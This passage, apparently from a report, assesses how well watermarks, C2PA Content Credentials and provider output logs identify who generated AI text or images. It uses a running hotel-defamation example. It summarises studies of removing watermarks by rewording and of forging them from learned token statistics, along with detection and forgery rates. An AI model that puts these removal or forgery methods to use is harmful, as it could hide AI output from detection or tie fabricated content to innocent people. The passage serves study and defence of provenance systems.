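Suppose Ruth and Dan each downloaded a copy of the same language model, which has a permanent watermark in its weights. An abusive post about the hotel tests positive for the watermark. This is very strong evidence that the model wrote the post, but every copy carries the same watermark, so the likelihood ratio between Ruth and Dan is 1, as it was for the crab.

Hosted services can avoid this by giving each account its own code. Gloaguen and colleagues note that this doesn't work for open-weight models, because developers generally release a single fixed model. They also don't consider forgery a basic problem for these models, since anyone with the weights can make the model write harmful text with a genuine mark. A positive test therefore reveals little about what either the developer or Dan did.

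Fine-tuning can sometimes narrow the list of suspects. If Dan had trained a private version of the model on hotel reviews, and the post matched that version better than the original, the suspects would be the people with access to his files. If he had uploaded that version to Hugging Face, the suspects would also include everyone who had downloaded it.

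## Experiments in which marks are removed or forged

Most of the losses described so far were accidental. An honest writer who changes a quarter of the words in a text destroys most of textGrain's signal, and ordinary fine-tuning weakens the marks in open-weight models. Researchers have also tested deliberate attacks, which either remove a mark so that marked content tests as unmarked, or forge one so that content tests as marked by a source that did not produce it.

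### Resistance to rewording and resistance to forgery

In *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026) tried to remove and forge the marks of eight existing text watermarks and a new one of their own, KeyedLex. To remove a mark, they reworded or edited marked texts. To forge one, they learned from samples of marked text which words the watermark favours, then wrote new text that used those words more often. They set each detector to classify 5% of unmarked texts as marked, so a forger who had learned nothing would still succeed about 5% of the time.

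The table gives the worst result for each watermark on two small open-weight models.

| Watermark | What the key depends on | Forgeries accepted | Signal lost to editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | Previous few tokens | 6–9% | 66–68% |
| Red-green, longer context | Previous few tokens | 5–7% | 80–93% |
| Red-green, shorter context | Previous token | 90–94% | 37–41% |
| SIR | Meaning of the text so far | 87–94% | 22–25% |
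| Unigram | Nothing (one fixed list of favoured words) | 100% | 15–18% |
| KeyedLex | Grammar of the previous sentence | 33–56% | 53–60% |

"Signal" here means the detector's ability to tell marked text from unmarked text. After losing two thirds of its signal, SynthID's detector ranked a marked text above an unmarked one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

SynthID-Text is harder to forge than Unigram but easier to remove by rewording. Its random-looking numbers depend on the last few tokens. Any particular run of tokens is rare, so a forger sees each set of numbers too seldom to learn it. Rewording destroys much of the signal, as it does with textGrain. Unigram favours the same words everywhere, so many of them survive rewording, but a forger who collects enough marked text can work out which words they are.

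Unigram would look excellent if tested only against rewording, as would SynthID-Text if tested only against forgery. Carmona and colleagues therefore judge each watermark by its worse result, since an attacker who has read the published design can choose the attack that works. This comparison is rough, because the share of forgeries accepted and the share of signal lost are different quantities. KeyedLex comes out best, but even without an attack, its detector found only 87.5% of the marked texts from one model at a 1% false positive rate, while SynthID-Text's found all of them. The experiments used SynthID-Text as Google released it, so they don't measure Anthropic's version or textGrain.

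A small change in how a watermark's key is set can make the watermark much harder to forge. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, found that forgers who had learned from a collection of marked texts succeeded with most of their texts when the key depended on the previous two tokens, but at most 3% of the time when it depended on the previous three.

### Genuine marks on altered text

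Someone can also misuse a mark without learning anything about it. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot for a 200-token hotel review, the service puts her account code in the text, and the review calls the beach clean. Dan changes "clean" to "filthy" and posts the result. Changing one word affects only a handful of the 200 scores, so the mark almost certainly survives, and the code that leads to Ruth probably does too.

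*DualGuard* (2025) points out that designing mainly to prevent removal makes this problem worse, since a mark that survives heavy editing also survives malicious editing. It describes resistance to forgery as largely underexplored. Even the checker for Lin and colleagues' signed watermark could accept Dan's version, though it might also recover the original wording, which would help Ruth a good deal.

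### What a public detector would give away

Companies keep their text detectors private partly because attackers could practice on them. Milis and colleagues measured how much access to a detector would help attackers, using Gumbel-max and red-green watermarks, each with one key and with two. All the detectors had a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| What the attacker can see | Marks removed by rewording | Best forgery rate |
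|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–95% | 0.1–0.4% |
| A yes or no for each text | 81–99% | 0.3–1.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.5–100% | 39–79% |

Attackers hardly need a detector to remove a mark. Rewording alone removed most marks and changed the texts by only about 0.05 on an automatic measure that scores an untouched text 0. Changing a tenth of the words in place removed far fewer, between 1.5% and 34%. Forgery, by contrast, succeeded at close to the false positive rate until the attacker could see detailed scores, and a single exact score for the whole text helped the attacker about as much as a score for every token. These results suggest that a company could publish yes-or-no answers with little risk of forgery, especially if it limited the number of queries.

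Milis and colleagues also tried the compromise that Sander and colleagues had proposed, in which the company publishes one of two keys and keeps the other. In untouched text the two keys share the signal about equally, so the difference

T = S(public) − S(private)

should be close to zero. A forger who can see only the public score raises that score and leaves the private one alone, so T grows. To decide whether T is suspiciously large, the company swaps the two scores at randomly chosen tokens, repeats this many times, and counts how often the swapped text gives a difference at least as large.

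This check caught many forgeries, but not enough to make a mark safe evidence. Forgers who could see every public score and allowed for the second check got nearly all their word-by-word forgeries past the public detector, and between 29% and 45% also passed both of the company's private tests. The same kind of attacker removed up to 99% of marks by rewording, compared with 81% for someone who reworded without seeing the scores. Milis and colleagues call the remaining risk "real but bounded". That is a fair description for a company deciding whether to publish a key, but someone accused because of a mark would worry much more that up to 45% of these forgeries passed the private tests.

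### The impossibility result

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under two assumptions, no watermark can be strong. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the output.

The first assumption is that the attacker can judge quality. Each answer y to a prompt x has a score Q(x, y) between 0 and 1, which the attacker can compute at least up to the level of the marked model's own answers. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes lead from any good answer to practically any other. The theorem is that, given a marked answer y, an efficient attacker can almost always find an unmarked answer y′ with Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y). The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge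 of the watermarking method.

To keep its false positive rate low, a detector can flag only a small fraction of all the good answers to a prompt. An attacker who keeps changing the text and rejects every change that lowers its quality eventually reaches what is in effect a random good answer, which the detector is unlikely to flag. The new answer has to be as good as the original, but it doesn't have to mean the same thing. If the prompt asked for an essay, another essay that would get the same grade is enough.

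Zhang and colleagues tested a removal attack on three text watermarks. Average detection scores fell from 3.5–8.2 standard deviations above chance to 0.7–1.6, below the usual 5% threshold of 1.645. GPT-4 also compared the altered texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to +1. Counting only the texts on which the attack succeeded, its scores averaged −0.07 to −0.09, a very slight preference for the originals.

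Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, answered that the assumptions fail in practice. They made up to 1,000 successive changes to marked texts and asked language models which of two possible originals each result came from. The models identified the right one in all 4,555 tests, with a stronger model deciding a few ties, so the changed texts were not random draws from the possible good answers. The best automatic judge of quality agreed with human ratings only about 77% of the time. The changes removed the mark in 26% of cases on average, and in about 10% after excluding texts that people judged to have lost quality.

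These figures seem to conflict with the 70–95% that Milis and colleagues got from plain rewording, but the tests differed in several ways. Two of the three watermarks that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested were designed to survive rewording. Their 10% also depends on human reviewers, while Milis and colleagues used an automatic measure of how much a text had changed. The theorem still stands, because Harel-Canada and colleagues dispute only whether its assumptions describe real attackers. Zhang and colleagues expect those assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

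A more practical reply is that ordinary users rarely try to remove marks. Zhang and colleagues partly agree, saying that weak watermarks, which survive only certain kinds of change, won't stop a determined attacker but can still make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient. None of these experiments measured how many people try. Trying also takes little effort with text, since one request to another chatbot is enough to reword it, and Han and Hashimoto noted that users already respond to text marks by paraphrasing.

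### Image watermarks since the 2024 contest

A public contest gave one of the clearest measures of how well skilled attackers can remove image watermarks. *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*, by Ding, An and colleagues, describes a 2024 NeurIPS competition that drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. Contestants tried to remove watermarks from images without visibly damaging them, in two tracks that gave them different amounts of information about the watermarks. On average, the top five teams removed the marks from at least 89% of the images while keeping high visual quality. Under the rules in NeurIPS's *Erasing the Invisible* (2024), human judges chose the winners, so that nobody could win by exploiting an automatic quality score.

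Newer marks have improved, but none withstands every attack. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 image watermarks against 34 kinds of alteration and attack, with detectors set to mistake one unmarked image in 10,000 for a marked one. Many recent marks survived moderate compression, blur and small crops, but rotation by an angle other than a right angle defeated many of them. Attacks that redraw the whole picture with another image model did the most damage.

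The marks that best survived redrawing were those the program adds while generating the picture. One of these, Gaussian Shading, hides its code in the starting noise, whose traces Goren and colleagues used as proof of authorship. But *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) reports that Gaussian Shading fails against forgery, while Stable Signature, a mark built into the image model's weights, resists forgery but is easy to remove. The trade-off that Carmona and colleagues found in text thus appears in pictures too, and an investigator can infer little about a mark's resistance to forgery from its high rank in a removal test.

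Abud and colleagues also put a second watermark over the first. Marks added to finished pictures mostly survived a second mark of a different type, but applying the same method twice usually erased the original code. The original tended to survive only if the method used a secret key and the second mark used a different key. A picture can therefore carry a readable code for the last program that handled it but no information about the program that made it.

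Google has published much higher detection rates for its own system. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 photographs to test the version that Google supplies to partners against 30 everyday changes, such as compression, colour filters and added text. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the detector found 99.98% of the marks, compared with 66% to 91% for seven rivals. With every change at its most severe, it found 99.72%. StegaStamp, which Abud and colleagues rank as the most robust of the marks added to finished pictures, had a detection rate of about 25% after spatial changes such as rotation.

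The 99.98% does not cover deliberate attacks. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. As one precaution, they want the service to return exactly the same marked picture whenever the model, prompt and seed are the same, because anyone who obtained two differently marked versions could compare them and learn about the mark. This is hard to reconcile with account codes. If an online service gave Ruth and Dan the same crab with different codes in it, the codes could be used to tell their copies apart, but anyone with both files could learn something about the watermark.

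### A missed mark and a false accusation

Removing marks mainly weakens negative results, while forging them weakens positive ones. In Milis and colleagues' test of the two-key Gumbel-max watermark, rewording without access to a detector removed 82% of the marks. Even if everyone reworded their texts this way, the detector would still find 18% of the marked texts and wrongly flag 0.1% of the others, so a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 180. A negative result would lower a 50% suspicion that a text came from the watermarked model only to 45%.

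Forgery makes positive results unreliable. By OpenAI's figures for unedited text, the detector flags text from the company's model 80 times as often as other text, so a positive result raises a suspicion of 10% to about 90%. If one in twenty texts from other sources were a successful forgery, the detector would flag about 6% of texts from other sources instead of 1%. The ratio would drop from 80 to about 13, and a positive result would raise the same suspicion only to 60%. An investigator usually can't know whether forgeries are that common.

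Suppose the crab in Ruth's gallery carries a watermark and the copy in Dan's post does not. This doesn't show that Dan removed it. His software may never have added one, since he and Ruth each chose how to run the model. He or a website may have destroyed the mark by rotating, cropping or compressing the file, or the detector may have missed it. For illustration, say that half the people who run the model use software that adds no mark, that ordinary handling destroys a tenth of the marks, and that deliberate removal works 89% of the time. An unmarked copy would then turn up about 95% of the time if Dan had tried to remove any mark and 55% of the time if he hadn't, a ratio of only 1.7.

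If the investigator draws no conclusion from the missing mark, the hotel is no worse off. A forged mark can lead to an accusation against someone who had nothing to do with the post, and that person may be unable to run the detector, let alone show that somebody else added the mark. The harm is greatest with account codes, which identify a customer. For images, Gowal and colleagues suggest accepting a mark only if the picture also matches a content fingerprint that the company stored when it generated the original. This would expose a genuine code copied onto an unrelated picture, as long as the company had kept its fingerprints long enough.

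## Content Credentials and image watermarks observed in use

Forgers can learn to imitate a watermark, but they can't sign a Content Credential as somebody else without that signer's private key. Leica, Canon, Nikon and Google have sold cameras or phones that can sign photographs, and OpenAI has attached credentials to images since 2024.

### How a program checks a manifest

The signed record, or manifest, has three parts, according to the coalition's own explanation of its standard (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are statements about the file, a claim gathers them and links them to the signer, and a signature protects the whole record against tampering. Every manifest must include at least two assertions. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other, called the hard binding, contains a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one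 pixel.

Under C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), the manifest for a new AI picture must give the time of creation, the name of the program that made the picture, and a code for the type of source. The code for a picture made entirely by a model is "trained algorithmic media". The program can also record the model's name, the prompt and any reference pictures.

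If the crab picture had a manifest, a thorough checking program would do the following:

1. It would compute the hash of the file again and compare it with the one in the manifest. A mismatch means that the file has changed since signing.
2. It would check the signature with the signer's public key. A failure here means that the manifest has changed.
3. It would read the signer's certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds the key, and check that the authority is on C2PA's trust list.
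4. It would check the timestamp, a signed note from a separate service confirming that this file and manifest existed at a certain moment.
5. It would ask whether the authority has since revoked the certificate.

Anyone can create their own certificate, so a manifest can pass the first two checks and fail the third. C2PA would call such a manifest valid but not trusted. A manifest without a timestamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires.

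None of these checks tests whether the statements are true. C2PA says credentials show only that the information is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the signer is on a known list. It describes them as "not a cure-all for misinformation". The NSA guidance likewise treats the contents of a manifest as claims by whoever signed them.

### Two valid manifests for one crab

Suppose Ruth and Dan both used software that signs its output with a trusted certificate. If their files are identical, the hashes match and both manifests pass every check. Each manifest shows that a signer made a statement about the picture by a certain time, but not that the picture has only one origin, because the process doesn't include a check for other people who made the same picture.

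The dates in a manifest don't settle who made a picture first. The signer supplies the creation time, and only the timestamp comes from an outside party. C2PA lets people who work offline add a timestamp later if their certificate hasn't expired. If Ruth makes a picture of a crab offline on Monday and timestamps it on Friday, while Dan makes and timestamps the same picture on Wednesday, Dan has the earlier trusted date even though Ruth made the picture first.

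A fuller manifest could make the problem worse. If it recorded the prompt and all the settings, including the seed, an investigator could rerun the model and confirm the record, but so could anyone else who read it, as with the worked example on the FLUX.2 page.

Credentials can, however, help distinguish a copy from a second run, which the pixels alone cannot do. When a C2PA program opens an existing file, it can list that file in the new manifest as a "parent". If Dan had opened Ruth's crab in such a program to brighten it, his manifest would list her image as the parent. If he had generated his own, his manifest would start with a "created" action. This depends on Dan using software that keeps the record, and someone who plans to defame a hotel has reason to avoid such software.

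The hotel may not need Dan's manifest. If Ruth's file is identical to his and her manifest describes it as AI output, it is also good evidence that Dan's picture is not a photograph of real rubbish, whichever of them made the copy he posted.

### Finding a lost manifest

A manifest is easy to lose, so some companies keep a copy in an online database and use the picture itself to find it. The picture can carry a watermark with an identification number that leads to the stored manifest, or the database can hold a content fingerprint to compare with the picture. The NSA guidance calls credentials with both backups "durable" and reports experiments in which researchers recovered them from printed copies.

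Young and colleagues counted 60 combinations of results that a checker might find when an image has a manifest, a watermark and a stored fingerprint, allowing for attacks and errors. Only 20 of these justified high confidence. In all 20, either the attached manifest passes its checks or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

Both situations require an exact match, which ordinary reposting can break. If a website recompresses Dan's picture, the watermark may survive and lead to the right manifest, but the hash will no longer match. The checker can't tell from the hash whether the website recompressed the file or somebody painted in more rubbish. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results and that companies give forensic investigators access to the rest. The hotel's investigator would probably be looking at one of these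 lower-confidence results.

Fingerprints are weaker still, because they have to tolerate small changes. For example, a system might compare a 64-bit fingerprint against a database of 100 billion pictures and count two fingerprints as a match if they differ in at most eight bits. About 5.1 billion of the 2⁶⁴ possible fingerprints are that close to any given one, so an unrelated picture matches with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which gives about 28 false matches per search. Real pictures resemble each other more than random numbers do, which would probably raise the figure. Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches, and they reject fingerprints as a route to high confidence.

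Ruth's and Dan's crab pictures are a harder case than two unrelated pictures because no reviewer could tell them apart. If only Ruth had registered hers, a search with Dan's picture would return her manifest, and he would seem to have copied a file he generated himself. If both had registered, the search would return two records, and a tool that displayed only the closest match would have to pick one arbitrarily.

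A watermark with an identification number would distinguish Ruth from Dan only if each had received a different number. A company that followed Google's precaution of always returning the same marked picture for the same model, prompt and seed would give them the same number. The checker would correctly report that both copies match the file the company signed.

### The camera that signed a pug

On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) announced new software for its Z6 III camera, including a service that put a certificate on the camera so that it could sign its photographs. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported that Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. Adam Horshack, a photographer, had found that the camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots into one, would produce a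 signed file dominated by a picture from a camera without the service.

Horshack later got his Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The camera signed it with its own key, so the hash, signature and certificate were all valid, and Horshack did not have to break the cryptography or steal a key.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service. Nikon therefore revoked every certificate it had issued, including those of photographers who had used the service honestly. It told users by email that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Nikon had little choice, because the fault had existed since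 launch, so timestamps could not separate good signatures from bad ones.

The revocation had less effect than it should have because the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, although C2PA's software could do so. Horshack's pictures failed only when he switched that check on. heise online's *Photo news* also noted that other checking sites went on accepting the falsified pictures. Nikon could not fix other people's tools, so Horshack asked the developers of one of them to make the check automatic.

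In August 2026, almost a year later, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported that the service was still disabled.

The number of false signatures was probably tiny, but an investigator can't rely on that when judging a disputed Z6 III photograph. People passing off fakes are much more likely to use the flaw than people taking holiday pictures, and their fakes are much more likely to be disputed. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline cameras cannot give high-confidence results, and they recommend secure hardware in the device. C2PA certificates now also record a security level, which reflects how well the signing product protects its keys and its processing. That is a sensible reform, though stronger protection for the key alone would not have prevented the false signature on the pug image.

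A camera that works correctly can still mislead, because someone can use it to photograph an image on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses this by checking that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject, not a flat image on a display. As of December 2026, the service covers still photographs but not video.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A file can carry a valid manifest and a watermark that contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, call this an Integrity Clash. They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, added Pixel Seal, a 256-bit watermark from Meta, and signed the pictures with two kinds of manifest. One stated that AI had made the picture, while the other recorded only an edit in a photo program and did not mention AI.

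Both manifests passed the cryptographic checks, and the detector found the watermark in both sets of pictures. A mark counted as present if the detector read at least 75% of the bits correctly. Guessing would get about 50% right, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so a detection by chance is almost impossible. The contradiction also remained when Nemecek and colleagues compressed the pictures, cropped them or simulated a screenshot before signing them.

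A checker that reads both signals can notice the conflict. The possible results, for a watermark that indicates AI, are:

| Manifest | Watermark | What the two support together |
|---|---|---|
| None, or invalid | Not found | Nothing either way |
| None, or invalid | Found | AI probably made or edited the picture |
| Valid, mentions AI | Found | AI was involved, on two pieces of evidence |
| Valid, does not mention AI | Found | A contradiction that needs an explanation |
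| Valid | Not found | The signer's account, with nothing to confirm or contradict it |

Nemecek and colleagues' combined checker classified all 3,500 test images correctly, but under easy conditions. The researchers knew which watermark to look for, while an investigator would need the detector for every watermark that might be present. The researchers also signed the images with a certificate they had made themselves, so a checker that consulted the trust list would have reported an unknown signer. The experiment therefore shows that the standard's logic permits the contradiction, but not that a product on the trust list would sign a contradictory image. The researchers knew of no working service that compared the two signals.

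A contradiction between an image's Content Credentials and its watermark doesn't prove that anyone lied. An editing program that opens an AI picture that has lost its manifest may be unable to tell where the picture came from, and can then honestly record only its own edits. C2PA's 2026 paper describes a field in which the program can label such a picture as AI-generated, but only if it already knows the picture's origin.

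Young and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which a real photograph looks artificial. Suppose the hotel did dump rubbish on the beach and a guest photographed it. Someone could discredit the photograph by using an AI tool to make a trivial change to the sky. The tool would correctly add a watermark and a manifest mentioning AI, and a crude checker would then label the whole picture as AI-generated. A better checker would show where the edit was, along with a small version of the original, so the viewer could see that the rubbish was already there. A watermark alone is evidence that AI was involved, but not that the scene is invented.

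### What is left after posting

Most people see pictures on social media, and the Content Credentials manifest may be gone by then. OpenAI says that uploading, downloading or resizing an image, changing its file format, or taking a screenshot can remove or break the manifest. Young and colleagues found that platforms take "vastly different approaches" to displaying provenance, which makes the information hard for users to find and understand. They want platforms to let users download the complete manifest. They also expect that most files will reach a checker with no usable signal until more companies adopt the standard.

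Many AI-generated images never had a provenance signal. Nemecek and colleagues cite an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which only 38% of the AI image generators surveyed had adequate watermarking.

A missing manifest is very weak evidence that a generator did not make a picture. As an invented example, suppose that a generator signs everything it makes and that 95% of its pictures lose their manifests before anyone checks them. An investigator who thought it 50% likely that this generator made a picture would lower that only to about 49% on finding no manifest. If the manifest survives and passes the checks, the investigator can be nearly certain that the generator made the picture. The real rate of loss would differ from platform to platform.

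In May 2026 Google extended SynthID checks from its Gemini app to Search, with Chrome to follow, and said it was adding checks for Content Credentials. By then people had used the Gemini check 50 million times.

### Google's public detector

On 7 October 2026, Kohli (2026) announced a separate website where anyone can test a picture, video or sound file for SynthID, in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Previously, only selected testers could use it. The site finds marks from Google, OpenAI, the chip company Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Simons (2026) reports that Apple will join them, in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*.

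Google put the number of marked items at 100 billion in May and more than 180 billion in October, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). If the two figures count the same things, Google and its partners marked more than half a billion items a day over that period.

The SynthID Detector site gives one of two results, which Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, drawing on the site's FAQ. "Watermark detected" means that a model using SynthID probably generated or edited the file. On its own, this result supports a claim that AI was used, but not a claim about which of the four companies was responsible. "Watermark not detected" means that the site found no confident signal. For video and sound, the site also marks the segments that carry the watermark.

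Google gives two reasons why a SynthID check might not flag an AI-generated image. The image may come from a model that doesn't use SynthID, including one that a partner ran before adopting the watermark, or heavy editing may have damaged the signal. Skilled attackers can also remove image watermarks. The site carries the warning "This is not a general AI detector".

The value of a clean result depends on which source the investigator suspects. In Google's published tests, a version of the image watermark survived everyday changes more than 99% of the time. If the website performs about as well, and nobody has tried to remove the mark, a clean result is strong evidence that a picture did not come from Google's current models. It is not evidence against FLUX.2, which the site does not cover. The crab picture would come back clean whether Ruth or Dan had made it, and so would a real photograph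 of a crab.

Google says that in very rare cases the detector reports a mark in a file that never had one, but the site gives no rate. People now make about a million SynthID checks a day across Google's products. If the false positive rate were 0.1%, the level Google used in its tests, and most of the files were unmarked, the detector would wrongly report a mark nearly a thousand times a day. The real rate may be much lower, but someone whose own photograph tests positive cannot look up how often such errors happen. Google advises people to collect more than one piece of evidence before making a decision.

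Google limits how many files each person can check per day on its detection website, forbids automated bulk checking, and keeps a short signature of each upload for 24 hours. Because attackers can practise on public detectors, Young and colleagues had recommended extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before any company opened one.

### Two signals from one company

OpenAI puts both Content Credentials and SynthID watermarks in its images. A Content Credentials manifest can hold a detailed history but rarely survives a screenshot, so OpenAI also uses SynthID, which usually survives one but holds far less information. OpenAI's public checker looks for both. In July 2026 the company added support for audio files and let other developers build the checker into their own software.

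An OpenAI image from 2025 may have a manifest but no SynthID mark, because OpenAI began adding the mark only in May 2026. A newer image with the mark but no manifest probably lost the manifest when someone took a screenshot of it or uploaded it to a website. A new, unedited image with a valid OpenAI manifest but no mark would be odd enough to justify a closer look.

If Ruth and Dan had both used ChatGPT, the two signals would identify OpenAI as the source of both pictures but, like OpenAI's text watermark, would not change the odds between Ruth and Dan.

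### Putting a name in the record

Putting each customer's name in the manifest is one way to tell two customers apart. The Creator Assertions Working Group's companion to the core C2PA standard lets people and organisations prove that they control a digital identity and attach it to a file. The NSA guidance describes this as useful for anyone worried about impersonation. If a politician signs every official photograph, a fake without the signature becomes harder to pass off as real.

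The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* sets out the case against making this routine. Some creators want their names permanently attached to their work, but others want to stay anonymous. A manifest can also record a photo's exact location. Either a name or a location could endanger a photographer documenting government abuses.

C2PA lets people remove some information from a manifest and asks software makers to let users choose whether to add credentials. The World Privacy Forum doubts that this is enough. Some kinds of statement cannot be removed, and C2PA acknowledges in its study of possible harms that removed information "may still be accessible" in some cases. A company could also build a product that ignores the guidance on choice. In the same study, C2PA acknowledges that tools using the standard could contribute to human rights violations and that states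 might abuse the system.

The choice may also become less free as credentials spread. The World Privacy Forum points out that a missing manifest can count against a file, and according to NSA guidance, the public may come to suspect files without one. Someone with a good reason to stay anonymous would then have to choose between revealing their name and being disbelieved.

A name in the record might not have helped the hotel. If Ruth had signed her crab picture with her name and Dan had reposted the file on a site that kept the manifest, a checker would have found Ruth's name on the picture under Dan's caption, and every step of the check would have passed.

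## Output logs and published misuse investigations

If Ruth and Dan had both made their pictures on a company's servers, the company's log could show that each account received the crab, and when. That might lead the hotel's investigator to both of them.

### What providers store

OpenAI tells developers that it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. The logs may contain prompts, responses and labels added by its safety software. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Some features also store content in order to work. A conversation saved through the developer service stays until the customer deletes it, while a transcription request leaves no stored content.

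Keeping logs for thirty days is short for an investigation. If the hotel found Dan's post six weeks after he made the picture, the log entry could already be gone.

OpenAI keeps even fewer records for business customers it approves for zero data retention. It stores neither their prompts nor the responses after processing a request. This option is available for its current image models. OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. It can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse.

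OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for misuse across a customer's related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of each alert. Anyone who wanted the text would have to get it from the customer, who might be the suspect.

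The account may also belong to a company. If Dan had used a photo app built on OpenAI's models, OpenAI's log might show only the app maker's account, and the maker would have to work out which user had asked for the crab.

### Searching the stored outputs

A log is much more useful if someone can search it for the entry that matches a disputed text. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed that providers search their stored outputs this way to recognise their own text. They had built a model that rewords whole paragraphs, which greatly weakened most of the detectors they tried. Because a reworded text keeps most of its meaning, they looked for stored outputs that meant nearly the same thing.

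Their program turns the disputed text and every stored output into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then finds the stored output with the highest cosine similarity to the disputed text. An exact copy scores 1. If the score passes a threshold, the provider reports the text as its own. The researchers also tried an ordinary keyword search, which worked better.

One test used 3,000 stored answers of 300 tokens each from GPT-2 XL, a small model. Keyword search found every unaltered answer and 97.8% of the most heavily reworded ones. A detector for a red-green watermark found only 55.8% of those reworded answers. Both methods wrongly flagged 1% of human-written answers.

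The search became less accurate as the log grew. For text in the style of Wikipedia, it found 90.0% of reworded passages among a million stored outputs and 80.4% among 15 million. For text in the style of old books, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 97.3%. Each extra entry, like each extra account code, adds another chance of a false match, so the provider has to set a stricter threshold to keep false positives at 1%. A popular service may produce 15 million outputs in a few days.

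The search found fewer than a quarter of the reworded passages when it had only 20 tokens to match. The rate rose with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens. Storage was less of an obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's outputs would fill about five terabytes a month, and that one search would take about two minutes on a laptop.

The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports a test in which five rounds of rewording cut the detection rate of searches of output logs by 75%. The survey leaves open whether the reworded texts kept their original meaning. If they didn't, the searches were arguably correct not to match them.

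Krishna and colleagues measured whether the search could tell that a text came from the service, but not whether the closest entry belonged to the right customer. At a 1% false positive rate, about one in a hundred human-written complaints about the hotel would falsely match a stored output, and that output would belong to a real customer.

### What a match proves

A log entry records which account received an output and when. Suppose an anonymous profile published a 300-word post at 14:10 on Monday accusing the hotel of dumping rubbish, and a chatbot's log shows that Ruth's account received the same 300 words at 14:02.

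With that much freedom in word choice, a second run would almost never produce the same text unless it used the provider's random numbers. The text therefore very probably came from Ruth's account. But she may have sent the draft to a friend who posted it, or put it on a public page where Dan found it. Somebody else may also have been using her account.

The order of events also matters. If her account had received the text at 15:00, after the post appeared, she might have pasted it into the chatbot to check its spelling. A customer can make a model repeat almost anything, so Song and Shahabi needed a selection rule even for their ideal ledger.

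Finding a one-line post in a provider's output log may not identify who posted it. Suppose 5,000 customers asked the same chatbot for a one-line complaint about a dirty beach, and the model chose among 1,024 equally likely versions. About five accounts would have received any given version. An investigator who stopped at the first matching account would have only one of about five candidates, and the real author might have used another chatbot or none. A provider that searches its log for an investigator should therefore report how many accounts match.

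The lack of a match in a provider's output logs does not clear anyone, because the log entry may have expired, the customer may have had a zero-retention arrangement, or the text may have come from another company's model.

When American federal judges decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit, one factor they consider is whether the method has a known error rate. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, questions whether AI-text detectors meet this test, partly because they wrongly flag many non-native writers of English. An exact match in a provider's log largely avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on judging style. The problem remains when the text has been reworded, and a court would want an error rate measured on that provider's own log.

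### A warrant for one account

In a case that became public in October 2025, US agents used this kind of search to try to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web. While chatting with an undercover agent, the administrator had described how he used ChatGPT and shared specific prompts and responses. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the warrant, which Forbes called the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data.

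The warrant asked OpenAI for the account that had entered one particular prompt and received two particular, lengthy responses. It also sought that user's other conversations, name, address and payment data. Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely because the request was so specific. Copying was also less of a concern than usual because the suspect had told the agent that the prompts were his, so the log's role was to connect his online persona to an account.

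OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet, and the government has arrested a suspect. The spreadsheet's contents are not public, so the arrest is not evidence that the government identified him from the log.

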